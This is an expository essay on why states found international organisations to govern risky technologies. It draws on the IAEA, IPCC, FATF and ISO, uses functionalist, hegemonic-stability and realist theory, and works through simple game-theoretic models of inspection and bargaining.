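# Why states create international organisations to govern risky technologies

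## What has to be explained

An international organisation is a standing body of states with agreed rules, regular meetings and usually a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare and carry out its work. European states founded the first in 1815 to manage shipping on the Rhine, and added unions for the telegraph and the post later in the century. By the early 1990s there were more than 300, according to Thompson and Snidal's *International organization*. Some deal with dangers that cross borders, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments are now setting up bodies for artificial intelligence.

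Governments guard their independence, and no world government makes them keep their agreements. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a central authority anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. Under anarchy, it is not obvious why international organisations should exist. Yet governments pay for permanent bodies that inspect their nuclear plants, assess evidence that may embarrass them or set rules for their banks. A few have gone further, and *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives the example of the European states that gave up national control of their money. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) seeks to explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others, when there is no enforcer in any of them.

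### Four bodies, and the words for them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to military use. It carried out more than 3,000 inspections for this purpose in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Its founding treaty is the IAEA Statute, and it had 181 member states in December 2025 (Wikipedia, *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*).

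The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change and reports on it to governments. It has 195 member states but no treaty of its own. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988, according to a January 2026 IPCC statement.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and publishes reviews of how well countries apply them. It has no founding treaty, and its members are 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, according to *The FATF* by Japan's Ministry of Finance.

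The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary technical standards that experts agree by consensus. Its members are 173 national standards bodies, and it is not based on a treaty between states. The World Economic Forum describes it as non-governmental in *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)*.

Only the IAEA clearly meets the usual definition of a formal international organisation. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal 2011) lists three criteria: a treaty, at least three member states, and a permanent secretariat or headquarters. Groups such as the G8 don't qualify, because their members share a purpose and meet regularly but have neither a treaty nor a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal treat the difference as one of degree, and place the G8, with its carefully planned summits, at the most formal end of the informal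 range. FATF is closer still to a formal organisation because it has a secretariat, though the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* (2015) notes that it has no binding founding instrument. Here, "informal organisation" means any standing body of states that is not based on a treaty, whether or not it has staff.

The IPCC meets that definition too, though two formal organisations created it. Thompson and Snidal call organisations created by other organisations "emanations" and report that they now make up the majority of intergovernmental bodies. ISO is a useful comparison because it is not an organisation of states, so it shows how far the work of agreeing on rules can go without one.

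A regime is broader than any of these. It consists of the rules, norms and procedures that states follow in one area, with or without an organisation. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons includes the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the practices of states that export nuclear equipment.

States can easily leave most of these bodies. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from 66 organisations, including the IPCC, as Argus Media reported in *US exits UN climate change bodies, multiple NGOs* (2026). It had in effect left the panel almost a year earlier. The administration kept its delegation away from a meeting in China, stopped its funding and nominated no authors, according to E&E News in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. An explanation of why states found such bodies therefore has to hold even when governments know that they and their partners may later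 leave.

### Separating the questions

Someone who asks why states created the IAEA may be asking any of four questions, and an answer to one often answers the others poorly.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each government pursues its own aims and happens to help the others, so nobody needs to negotiate. Governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another, which they have reason to do only where those policies would otherwise conflict. In his example, most countries gain from trade overall, but governments shield industries that lose, push the cost onto foreigners, and then have to bargain. An explanation of why states cooperate therefore has to identify a conflict and something that all sides gain by settling it.

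Even then, states may not need a standing organisation. Koremenos and colleagues note that most two-country treaties have none, and that governments facing a new issue would first ask whether national measures are enough and whether an existing body could handle it. In 1998, Abbott and Snidal wrote in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* that theory still did not explain why formal organisations exist. They sought to explain this by two properties, centralisation (one body does a task on behalf of all) and independence. A treaty that promises inspections, for example, needs someone to employ the inspectors.

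Vabulas and Snidal give a more everyday example. English schools each played football by their own rules, so games at the universities, where former pupils of different schools met, were chaotic. By 1863 London clubs had written a common code in only a few meetings. But they kept arguing with the Sheffield clubs, and it took a permanent Football Association to end the dispute and adjust the rules as the game grew. A standing body can do more than a single agreement on current rules because it can also handle disputes and revisions that nobody foresaw.

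The form of the body needs its own explanation. Koremenos and colleagues compare institutions on five features: who may join, which issues they cover, how much a central body does, who controls decisions, and how easily the rules change. Thompson and Snidal concede that early regime theory explained why international organisations arose but not why they took the form they did. Disputes between theories are often about form. Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal bodies when they want speed, flexibility or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that such bodies often serve officials in powerful states who want to keep their autonomy, and politicians who want to get round opponents at home. Both explanations fit a body without a treaty, and both are consistent with that body doing useful work.

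Finally, an explanation has to account for timing, because a benefit that was available for decades cannot by itself explain why a body was founded in a particular year. Criminals laundered money long before ministers set up FATF in 1989. Thompson and Snidal find that the greatest growth in organisations came after the two world wars, which fits ISO (1947) and perhaps the IAEA (1957), but not the IPCC or FATF. Keohane adds that governments usually build new regimes on older ones, and that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. So states can have different reasons for founding a body and for keeping it. FATF began as a temporary forum, and its ministers made its mandate open-ended only in 2019.

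### What stands in the way of cooperation

Two shops on the same street agree to close on Sundays. Each would earn most by opening while the other stays shut, but if both open, both work a seven-day week for little extra trade. This is an enforcement problem, in which each party gains by cheating while the others comply. Game theorists model it as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition can ease the problem, because a shopkeeper who expects to face the same neighbour next week has reason not to provoke him. Keohane applies the same logic to states that deal with each other year after year. But repetition helps only if each side can see what the other does, and a hidden enrichment plant is much harder to see than an open shop.

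The football clubs had a coordination problem instead. Players gain when everyone follows the same code, and none gains by playing a different one, so a rule largely enforces itself once the parties have agreed on it. Thompson and Snidal conclude that states facing an enforcement problem should build bodies that monitor and punish, while a coordination problem requires very little monitoring or punishment. The contrast between the IAEA's inspectors and ISO's voluntary standards fits this argument, but it is weak support because the two cases were picked with the answer already known.

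Even when everyone would gain from acting alike, they can disagree about which rules to share. Every club would have liked the common code to be its own. Distributional conflict, or disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial agreements to choose, also occurs in enforcement problems. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of Pacific coast salmon, where Canada and the United States may know how many fish their fleets will catch in total but still have to decide how to divide them. Expecting an agreement to matter for a long time discourages cheating, but they argue that it also makes bargaining harder, because each side has more to lose from a bad division.

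Such conflict continues after states create an organisation. In July 2026 Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna complained that the IAEA spends most of its regular budget on safeguards (its checks on nuclear material) and leaves technical cooperation dependent on extra contributions. The agency's members include states that want reactors and states that fear bombs, and they disagree about how it should spend its budget.

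The remaining difficulty is getting anyone to pay for what economists call public goods. A street lamp is one example. It lights the road for every household, including those that paid nothing, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for the next. Each household is therefore tempted to let the neighbours pay. The lamp may still go up if one rich household wants it badly enough, or if the street is short enough for everyone to know who has paid. Keohane applies this reasoning to states, which are few compared with the members of most large groups. He also reports Snidal's point that regimes seldom supply pure public goods. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, for example, which gives outsiders a reason to join. The IPCC's published assessments are closer to a pure public good, because a government that stops paying for them can still read them.

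### When a technology is risky

A badly made ladder injures the person who climbs it, and national law can deal with the maker. Technologies that lead governments to seek help abroad have at least one of three features that ladders lack.

The harm may cross borders. Greenhouse gases from a power station warm the whole planet, so a country that cuts its own emissions pays the full cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit. This is the same problem as the street lamp, except that the cost is too large for any one country to pay alone.

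The civilian and military uses of a technology may overlap. A state that forgoes nuclear technology loses the electricity and medical isotopes it could provide. If the state buys the technology for those purposes, it also comes closer to a weapon, and its neighbours cannot tell from the purchase what it intends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed this problem by promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, as Koremenos and colleagues describe it. This exchange depends on some way of distinguishing peaceful from military use.

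One careless actor may also endanger everyone. Money laundering is not a technology, but it shows this problem more clearly than most technologies do, because criminals can move their funds through whichever country checks least. FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) refers to people who exploit lax laws or weak oversight in some countries to finance weapons of mass destruction. High standards among members are therefore not enough. Koremenos and colleagues give the general reason for including more countries, which is that excluded states may evade or undermine the rules. FATF has kept its own membership small but reaches non-members through regional bodies. FATF (2026) put the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions.

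### Usefulness and origin

Each of these difficulties suggests a job for an international body, but this does not show that states founded the body to do that job. Keohane, whose functional theory explains regimes by the benefits that governments expect from them, raises this objection himself. He writes that private property helps people coordinate under capitalism, but that this does not refute Marx or Rousseau, who held that its inventors wanted to exploit others. A useful institution may have arisen for some other reason or by accident. Its usefulness also does not show that another design would have done worse, or that states will create every body that would benefit them.

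Keohane sees two ways to close the gap. An investigator can show that the founders foresaw the benefits and designed the body to produce them. Or the investigator can show that bodies that fail at their function disappear, as unprofitable firms do, so that only useful ones remain to be observed. Keohane sets the second route aside because states rarely disappear, but organisations do. Thompson and Snidal report that more than a third of those in existence in 1981 were defunct by 1992. Many of these were in Eastern Europe, where the political order that had sustained them was collapsing, so the figure is little help in judging whether the useless ones disappeared first. The main task is still to establish what the founders expected.

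No single kind of evidence can establish why states create these organisations. Theory supplies predictions, such as more monitoring where the temptation to cheat is greater. Statistical studies can test whether such a pattern holds across many agreements, and Roger uses a dataset of formal and informal organisations founded since 1950 to test an explanation from domestic politics. But a dataset of organisations omits those that governments considered but never founded, and two motives can produce the same pattern. In an experiment, a researcher can change a single condition and see whether people choose to set up an institution, but the participants are volunteers with small stakes rather than governments.

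Archives provide the most direct evidence of motive. Koremenos and colleagues observe that causes must be sought in the sequence of institutional changes and the reasons for them, and memoranda from before a body's founding record what officials expected without knowing how it would turn out. Researchers can also use archives to test less flattering accounts, such as the claim by Pielke (2026), in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, that Washington helped create the IPCC to push back against climate activism. Officials write to persuade their superiors as well as to inform them, so researchers need to check the papers against what governments later did. Observers of the new AI bodies can record their predictions in advance, but they must usually work from public statements because the internal papers are still closed.

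## The functional theory

In 1943 David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in Britain, published the pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Other writers were drafting constitutions for a world federation. Mitrany thought governments would never agree on one, but that they could agree to run shipping, railways or disease control together, and that in each case the task would determine what sort of body was needed. He expected that as these bodies multiplied, people would come to rely on them and have more to lose from war. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), he wrote, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." His work was a programme for peace more than an explanation of what governments do.

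The later functional theory kept little of the earlier one beyond its name and its interest in tasks. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) assumed that governments pursue their own interests and asked when they would want a regime. He wrote that regimes can serve narrow interests, and that even where they raise total welfare, states will keep trying to push the burden of adjustment onto one another.

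Earlier scholars had mostly asked who would supply a regime, and many answered that a dominant state would. Keohane asked about demand, meaning why governments want regimes at all. Governments already make thousands of particular agreements, for instance to cut a tariff or hold an exchange rate steady. They could negotiate each one from scratch, but they usually do so within a wider set of rules. The United States, Japan and the European Community, for example, agreed to cut tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed much of world trade. Because governments must also bargain over the regime itself, Keohane had to explain why they take on the extra work.

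Keohane's answer assumes that governments choose regimes voluntarily, but only in a limited sense. Powerful states shape the options, and weaker states choose among those that remain. Given those options, a member must be at least as well off inside the regime as outside it, though it may be worse off than before the powerful states narrowed its choices. Outsiders may also lose, and some regimes, such as cartels and alliances, exist to disadvantage them.

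### When bargaining would be enough

Smoke from a factory does 100 a week of damage to the sheets at a laundry next door, and a filter would cost 60. If the law makes the factory pay for the damage, the factory will buy the filter because it costs less than the damage. If the law lets the factory smoke, the laundry will offer the factory between 60 and 100 to fit one. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it.

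The economist Ronald Coase used reasoning of this kind in 1960 to show that people can sometimes deal with harm to others by bargaining, without a regulator. This holds only if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. If the neighbours disagree about who has the right to the air, each may wait for the other to pay. If there are three factories, the laundry may not know whose soot is on the sheets. If the smoke reaches two hundred laundries, the cost of bringing them together may exceed the 40 that the filter would save.

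Keohane inverted the Coase theorem to explain when regimes are useful. If all of Coase's conditions held between states, governments could settle everything by separate deals and regimes would be worthless. A regime can therefore help only where at least one condition fails. All of them fail in world politics, because no world government assigns liability, states hide much of what others need to know, and negotiations are slow and expensive. A regime is useful to the extent that it reduces these problems.

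He thinks regimes help more with some of them than with others. Regimes create what he calls "bits and pieces of law", but a state cannot count on these to make another state pay. He puts much more weight on the way regimes lower transaction costs and improve information.

The inverted theorem cannot explain on its own why regimes are common in one field and rare in another because, according to Keohane, the conditions that make a regime useful are always present. To predict where regimes will appear, he looks at how much business governments have with one another and at the quality of the information a regime provides, both of which vary.

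### The cost of bargaining

Suppose 40 states want to exchange safety reports about a technology. They need 780 bilateral links (40 × 39 ÷ 2) if each deals separately with every other, but only 40 links if each deals with one centre. A new member adds 40 links to the bilateral system and one to the central system. With three states, both systems need three links.

The comparison somewhat overstates the centre's advantage, because many pairs of states have nothing to discuss, and a link to a centre may cost more than a link to a neighbour, since the centre needs staff and a building. But if all 40 states needed to be in touch with one another, a centre would still save money even if each central link cost 19 times as much as a bilateral one. A stronger objection is that 40 governments could hold one conference and sign a text, which would also avoid 780 separate negotiations and would not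 require a permanent centre.

Whether states need a lasting framework depends on how often they have to negotiate. Keohane expects a regime only where making agreements separately would cost more than setting up a framework and making the same agreements within it. Suppose a separate agreement costs 10, an agreement within the framework costs 4, and setting up the framework costs 30. Five agreements cost 50 either way, and with six or more the framework is cheaper.

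This is why he expects more regimes in policy fields with greater "issue density", meaning more issues and more important ones. Issues in a dense field also affect one another. A government may be able to cut industrial tariffs only if others cut agricultural ones, and a navy's right to pass through a strait may depend on what governments decide about territorial waters in general. Thompson and Snidal find a similar pattern over a longer period. They argue that states founded few formal organisations before the nineteenth century because states depended on one another too little to see much need for them.

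A regime also makes it easier to trade concessions. A government that loses from one agreement may accept it in return for a gain on another, which economists call a side-payment. Governments have no currency for favours, so they need to negotiate several issues together. But Keohane points out that a regime can also obstruct such trades, because ministries tend to organise themselves along the same lines as the regimes they deal with. If shipping and fisheries fall under different regimes, they will tend to fall under different ministries too, and the ministry that would lose from a trade-off between them has little reason to agree for the sake of the other.

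### Information and promises

Easier bargaining helps even when governments want the same thing, but information matters most when they want different things. Keohane takes three problems from the economics of insurance and used cars.

A government may refuse a deal if it suspects that its partner knows something it does not, just as a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one may refuse to buy at all. An agreement may also make its members more careless, as fire insurance can make people less careful with matches. Some governments will sign without meaning to comply, or without being able to. The most eager applicants may also be the least useful partners. In a scheme to share research, weak states are eager to join because they have much to gain and little to give, while the strong states whose research everyone wants may stay away.

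A small model shows how information can make a promise credible. Two states agree to restrain a dangerous activity, and in each round each state complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If one cheats alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, the enforcement problem described earlier. Once a state discovers that the other has cheated, cooperation ends and both get 1 in every later round.

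Whether the agreement holds depends on two numbers. The first, d, is the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. At d = 0.7, a payoff in the next round counts for 70 per cent of the same payoff now. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the agreement will last, will have a low d. The second, k, is the number of rounds a state can cheat before the other side finds out.

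A state that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 for k rounds and 1 from then on, which is worth (5 − 4dᵏ) ÷ (1 − d). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

At d = 0.7, complying is worth 10, and the results are as follows.

| Rounds until the other side finds out (k) | dᵏ | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
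|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.49 | 10.1 | No, narrowly |
| 3 | 0.34 | 12.1 | No |
| 4 | 0.24 | 13.5 | No |

If cheating takes four rounds to detect, each state does better by cheating, and neither can rely on the agreement because each knows this about the other. If they set up an inspectorate that finds cheating after one round, the agreement holds, even though the payoffs and the states' patience are unchanged. The inspectors only let the other state find out in time, and that state punishes the cheating by ending its cooperation. Keohane likewise argues that a regime can supply information but has no means of coercion, so any sanctions must come from its members.

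Suppose each state pays a fee for inspectors in every round for as long as cooperation lasts, including the round in which it cheats. At d = 0.7 and with detection after one round, the agreement survives a fee of up to about 1.14. This limit is below 2, the amount each state gains per round when both comply instead of both cheating, because the fee makes cooperation less valuable and so gives a state less to lose by cheating. At a fee of 1.5, both states would still prefer an honoured agreement with inspectors to no agreement, but each would do better by cheating, so the agreement would fail.

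Some states in the model would also have no use for inspectors. The agreement holds at a d of 0.85 even if detection takes four rounds, and it fails at a d below 0.5 even if detection takes one. In this model, demand for an inspectorate comes from the states in between, which care enough about the future to be deterred by early discovery but not by late discovery.

In real cases, inspectors miss violations, and a false accusation can end cooperation even when both sides were complying. A state that used its four rounds to build a bomb also wouldn't go back to a payoff of 1 afterwards, because it would have the bomb. Early detection is therefore more important than it appears in the table, but the threat to end cooperation is less frightening to a state that is close to having a bomb.

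In *After Hegemony* (1984), which develops the article's argument, Keohane also relies on reputation. A government that breaks one agreement may find it harder to get partners for the next. Reputation works better when rules are clear, because other governments then have a standard for judging its conduct. Keohane also relaxes the assumption that governments calculate everything. Officials are short of time and attention, so they value rules that spare them a fresh decision each time. The theory can therefore apply to governments that calculate much less than the two states in the model.

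What states know about each other also depends on how their governments work. Negotiators need to know how badly a partner wants an agreement and whether it would keep its word in a crisis, and official statements seldom reveal this. Keohane argues that open, even disorderly, governments make better partners because their officials talk to foreign colleagues and their quarrels are visible. Secretive governments arouse more suspicion. Secrecy could raise or lower the demand for an organisation, because it makes an agreement riskier but also gives the other side more reason to want inspectors.

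The regimes discussed so far control what their members do. Keohane also describes regimes that work like insurance. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in the 1970s, requires its members to share oil in an emergency. This is useful even if nobody prevents the shortage. But insurance works only if the disaster is likely to strike some members and spare others. Neighbouring countries could pool funds against an accident at one reactor, but they would need a control regime for a harm that hit all of them at once and equally hard.

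### Why a formal organisation

In the model, the inspectorate matters only because it shortens the time to discovery. States can sometimes do that themselves. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each relied on its own satellites to check on the other, and they created no international inspectorate. So the need for information does not by itself explain why states set up a formal organisation.

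Abbott and Snidal explain why states use international organisations by centralisation and independence. Centralisation gives members a stable structure and a staff for their common work. Some of its benefits are routine. Delegates know where and when they will meet, someone has drafted the papers, and the rules of procedure are already settled. A central body can also pool money or run a laboratory that no member would pay for alone. The 780 links and the sixth agreement are both arguments for centralisation.

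Independence means that the body can act with some freedom from its members within a defined area. If Washington announces, based on satellite images, that a rival is cheating, other governments may suspect its motives, and most have no satellites of their own to check the claim. A finding by inspectors who answer to many states is harder to dismiss. States may also find it easier to accept inspection by such a body than by a rival's officials.

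Abbott and Snidal give a less comfortable example of the same advantage, which they call laundering. A government that would find it humiliating to take money and policy advice from another state can take both from an international lender, even if that state has a large say in the lender's decisions. This works only while the lender seems independent. They also think an organisation can do more than carry out its members' bargains, by speaking for the states as a community, developing shared values and acting on them. That role goes well beyond reducing transaction costs and gives the organisation some part in shaping what governments want.

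When states give an organisation independence, its staff may use it in ways the founders dislike, and governments know this when they write the rules. Abbott and Snidal accept that members, especially the powerful ones, can limit an organisation's freedom, ignore its decisions or close it down. They argue that even partial independence can be useful. An organisation that its members can close down is still a better judge of whether a rule has been broken than a state with a stake in the outcome.

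In practice, governments often do without a formal body. Biersteker and colleagues (2021) describe a turn towards informal organisations that began in the 1980s and accelerated in the 1990s. Their examples include the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which governments work together to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The George W. Bush administration set it up as one of several "coalitions of the willing" (Daugirdas and Linos, 2023). The initiative fits poorly with Abbott and Snidal's account, since one might expect states to want a formal body for such a serious and contentious task.

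But Daugirdas and Linos point out that states have also continued to found formal organisations and give new powers to existing ones. A functional theorist can explain both trends by saying that states choose formality when they need neutral staff and informality when they need speed. This explanation is useful only if the theorist can predict which need will be greater. Scholars have tried to derive such predictions and test them across many agreements, and their results are covered later with the statistical studies.

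### From function to cause

In a footnote, Keohane defines "function" as the consequences of an activity, especially its usefulness, and adds that he does not offer it as an explanation of the activity. Knowing a regime's function helps to show why governments have an incentive to create one. But the incentive leads to a regime only if some government notices it, acts on it and persuades others to join.

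Often no single state would gain enough from an international organisation to justify setting it up. Suppose an organisation would bring 40 states a benefit of 3 each, 120 in all, and that setting it up would cost the organiser 10. The world as a whole would gain 110, but any state that organised it would lose 7. Keohane acknowledges that a regime needs an entrepreneur, usually a government, that expects to gain more than it spends on organising the others. The supply of organisations may therefore depend on large states that can hope to capture a big enough share of the benefits.

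A field crowded with issues increases the demand for a regime, but it can also make one harder to supply, because negotiators have more to disagree about. Keohane cites the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, where links between issues made agreement harder. He therefore does not predict that growing interdependence will always produce more regimes.

Even when states agree to create a body, they may not set it up. In April 1975 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, agreed on a Financial Support Fund that would lend to members in difficulty and spread the risk among them all. It never came into operation. Keohane uses the fund as an example of an insurance regime, but it is an equally good example of unmet demand for an institution, since governments had recognised the need clearly enough to negotiate the fund.

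Useless organisations create the opposite difficulty. If some survive for decades without doing much for anyone, usefulness cannot be the general reason why organisations exist. A functionalist can always find some service that such a body provides, but the explanation becomes circular if survival counts as proof of usefulness. To avoid this, researchers would have to judge how great the need was before an organisation was founded, and include cases where the need was great but states created no organisation.

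As discussed earlier, an organisation's usefulness could explain why it exists if its founders foresaw that usefulness, or if useful bodies were selected over useless ones. Functional theorists can add learning as a third explanation.

How much selection can explain depends on how fast useless organisations close. In an invented example, governments found 100 organisations, half of them useful, and each year 1 per cent of the useful ones and 2 per cent of the useless ones close. After 30 years, the useful share has risen only from 50 to about 58 per cent. Many useless organisations could therefore survive even if they are more likely to close than useful ones. Selection would also explain only which organisations survive, not why governments founded them.

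Learning is more plausible for bodies that start small. Governments try out a modest arrangement, see what it does for them, and then extend it or let it lapse. Keohane describes part of this process, in which officials come to rely on a regime that proves to be a good source of information, and demand for it grows. He borrows a model of cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which good communication and cooperation reinforce each other. Starting this cycle takes much better conditions than sustaining it. This would explain why a regime can outlast the conditions in which it was founded, and it fits the history of FATF, which began as a temporary forum.

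But governments need feedback to learn whether an international organisation works, and that feedback is poor where disasters are rare. If a nuclear inspectorate finds no violations in ten years, it may have deterred them all or failed to detect some. A government also cannot learn from a body that does not exist yet, although it can learn from an older one in another field.

The theory therefore explains a founding mainly by the founders' foresight, and Keohane has stood by this view. In E-International Relations' *Interview* he says that institutions are meant to serve their founders, who think rationally about the effects those institutions will have. He accepts that people often lack information and make mistakes. This allows the theory to account for bodies that disappoint, since founders can expect benefits that never arrive. But without evidence of what the founders expected at the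 time, it could also be used to excuse any failure. If officials wrote before the founding that they wanted inspectors because they could not otherwise trust a promise, that would support the theory even if the inspectors later proved useless. An organisation's success would not support the theory if nobody mentioned the benefit until years after the founding.

The model also treats each of its two states as a unified, rational actor. Haggard and Simmons, in their critical review *Theories of International Regimes* (1987), complained that recent work had returned to this assumption. In a real government, the foreign ministry may expect the organisation to make a promise more trustworthy, while the energy ministry expects a market for reactors and the finance ministry expects an expense. All of them may be right, but the government may found the organisation for the sake of only one of these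 effects.

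## Theories that start from power

The functional theory does not explain who will bear the cost of setting up an organisation that many states want. Some scholars argue that a powerful state will, and they explain the organisation by that state's interests. Others think power matters mainly when states choose the organisation's terms, or that it can push a state to join an organisation it wishes had never been founded.

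### Who pays for order

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain was no longer able to keep the world economy open and the United States was unwilling to. Political scientists developed this argument into the theory of hegemonic stability. A hegemon is a state far wealthier or stronger than the rest. It gains so much from open trade or steady exchange rates that it will maintain them even if no other state contributes.

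*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes three periods that supporters of hegemonic stability theory cite as evidence. Britain dominated the world economy under the classical gold standard, and the United States did so under Bretton Woods, the system of managed exchange rates that lasted until 1971. Between the wars, no state was dominant and the monetary system was unstable. But three periods are very few, and governments between the wars also had to deal with war debts and reparations, which may have contributed to the instability.

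Keohane accepts that a hegemon can help to create order, and that the United States led the building of the post-war economic regimes. But he argues that even a hegemon depends on cooperation, though on unequal terms, and has to work to keep it. He disagrees mainly about what happens when the hegemon declines. In his view, regimes can outlive its dominance because maintaining a regime is easier than creating one. If the post-war regimes had depended on dominance, they should have failed as the American lead shrank. States even created a new organisation, the International Energy Agency, in 1974, when the United States was less dominant than it had been in 1945. Washington led the effort, so a leading state still mattered, but it did not need to be far more powerful than the others.

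Snidal went further in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing that a few medium-sized states can take over from a hegemon. Suppose that keeping trade open costs 30 a year. At first one state gains 45 from it and three others gain 5 each, so the large state pays the whole bill and keeps 15. Later, each of the four gains 15. None of them would now pay 30 alone, but if they split the bill, each pays 7.5 and keeps 7.5, which leaves the three smaller states better off than when they paid nothing. Each would still prefer the others to pay, but in a group of four, a state that doesn't pay is easy to identify.

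He also pointed out that a state strong enough to supply order alone may be strong enough to make others pay for it. Weaker states may then contribute more than they gain, so a hegemon's leadership does not prove that everyone benefits. The theory's account of supply is still broadly compatible with Keohane's, since a hegemon or a small group of states can act as an entrepreneur that can expect to recover the cost of organising the others.

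### Rivals and relative gains

Mearsheimer (1994) takes a more hostile view in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, arguing that institutions hardly matter, whoever pays for them. He is a realist, meaning that he explains world politics by how states compete for power and security. He reasons that states can attack one another, can never be certain of one another's intentions, and have no higher authority to rescue them, so a state that wants to survive tries to be stronger than its rivals.

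Such a state therefore considers relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rivals, as well as its own gains. If a deal brings one state 10 and another 4, both are richer, but the second may still refuse it because the first could turn its larger gain into weapons. Cheating is also more dangerous in military matters, where a brief advantage may be enough to win a war.

Mearsheimer accepts that states can cooperate by making deals that roughly match the distribution of power and by settling worries about cheating, as the superpowers did in their arms control agreements. But he holds that the strongest states shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, and that these institutions have little effect of their own. In his account, NATO was an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet threat, and the balance of power, rather than NATO itself, kept the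 peace in Europe.

He also accuses functional theorists of neglecting security. He writes that they mostly study trade and money, where states' interests only partly conflict. If he is right, their theory is least reliable for the technologies that governments fear most.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reject this limit. Realists say that states must plan for the worst because they cannot know what others intend. Keohane and Martin reply that this uncertainty makes information especially valuable, since a state that knows more can adopt less wasteful policies. The inspectorate in the earlier model provided such information, and the model worked the same way whether the states were hiding tariffs or warheads.

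They ask when states care about relative gains, and cite later work by Snidal which found that the concern has little effect once more than two states are involved. To see why, suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus 0.7 times its rivals' average gain. If it has one rival, a deal that gives it 3 and the rival 5 is worth 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, so it refuses. If it has nine equally dangerous rivals and only one of them gains 5, their average gain is about 0.56, so the deal is worth about 2.6 and the state accepts. Refusing could even leave it behind if the others made deals among themselves.

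The calculation also suggests that relative gains matter most where two states dominate a field, as the United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear weapons. Yet both were founding members of the IAEA. Mearsheimer could answer that IAEA inspections mainly restrain other states, so joining had little effect on the balance of power between the two.

Mearsheimer has trouble explaining why governments spend so much on institutions that, in his view, have little effect. According to Keohane and Martin, he attributes this spending to the ideology of American policymakers, who dislike realism. They find this explanation hard to reconcile with a theory in which power drives what states do. A realist could give a better answer by saying that strong states create institutions because they are useful. But institutions can be useful only if they have some effect, so the remaining dispute would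 be over how much effect they have and for whom.

Keohane and Martin also compare Mearsheimer's forecasts with what happened. In 1990 he had written that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. In 1995 the Community, by then the European Union, admitted three new members, and NATO was planning to enlarge. This counts against the forecasts, but less against his milder claim that NATO would have to disappear or adapt to the new distribution of power, because enlargement could be a way of adapting.

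In *The False Premise of Realism*, Ruggie (1995) agrees that American leaders pursued power after 1945, but shows that they repeatedly chose institutions that prominent realists opposed. To defend Europe, President Truman chose a treaty that promised every member equal protection, instead of separate guarantees to individual countries or a North American alliance linked to a European one. George Kennan, then head of policy planning at the State Department, would have preferred commitments limited in time and tied to particular dangers. The United States also supported European unification, although realists warn against helping an ally become strong enough to compete.

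Ruggie also uses the nuclear agency as an example. When Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked the Senate to approve its statute, he argued that "atomic energy materials and know-how will spread, Agency or no Agency", and that without supervision nuclear weapons might become common. Ruggie notes that by 1995 there were fewer than half as many actual and potential nuclear powers as experts had predicted around 1960. This is weak evidence that the agency worked, since alliances and cost also discouraged governments from building nuclear weapons. Dulles's speech is better evidence of why the United States supported the agency, though he was trying to win votes.

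These cases show that the balance of power did not determine the form of the post-war institutions. They are weaker evidence that power was secondary, because the strongest state made the choices, and Ruggie grants that it would not have promoted European unity without the Soviet threat.

### Good agreements, unequal shares

States that do not fear each other can still disagree over the terms of an agreement. Suppose two states need a common technical standard, but each has industries built around a different one. In each cell below, the first number is what state A gets and the second is what B gets.

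| | B adopts the first standard | B adopts the second standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the first standard** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts the second standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Either common standard is better for both states than none, and once they share one it largely enforces itself, as with the football clubs. The two standards produce the same total benefit, and switching from one to the other helps one state only by hurting the other, so efficiency does not determine which one they choose. Both lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that cannot be changed to help one party without hurting another.

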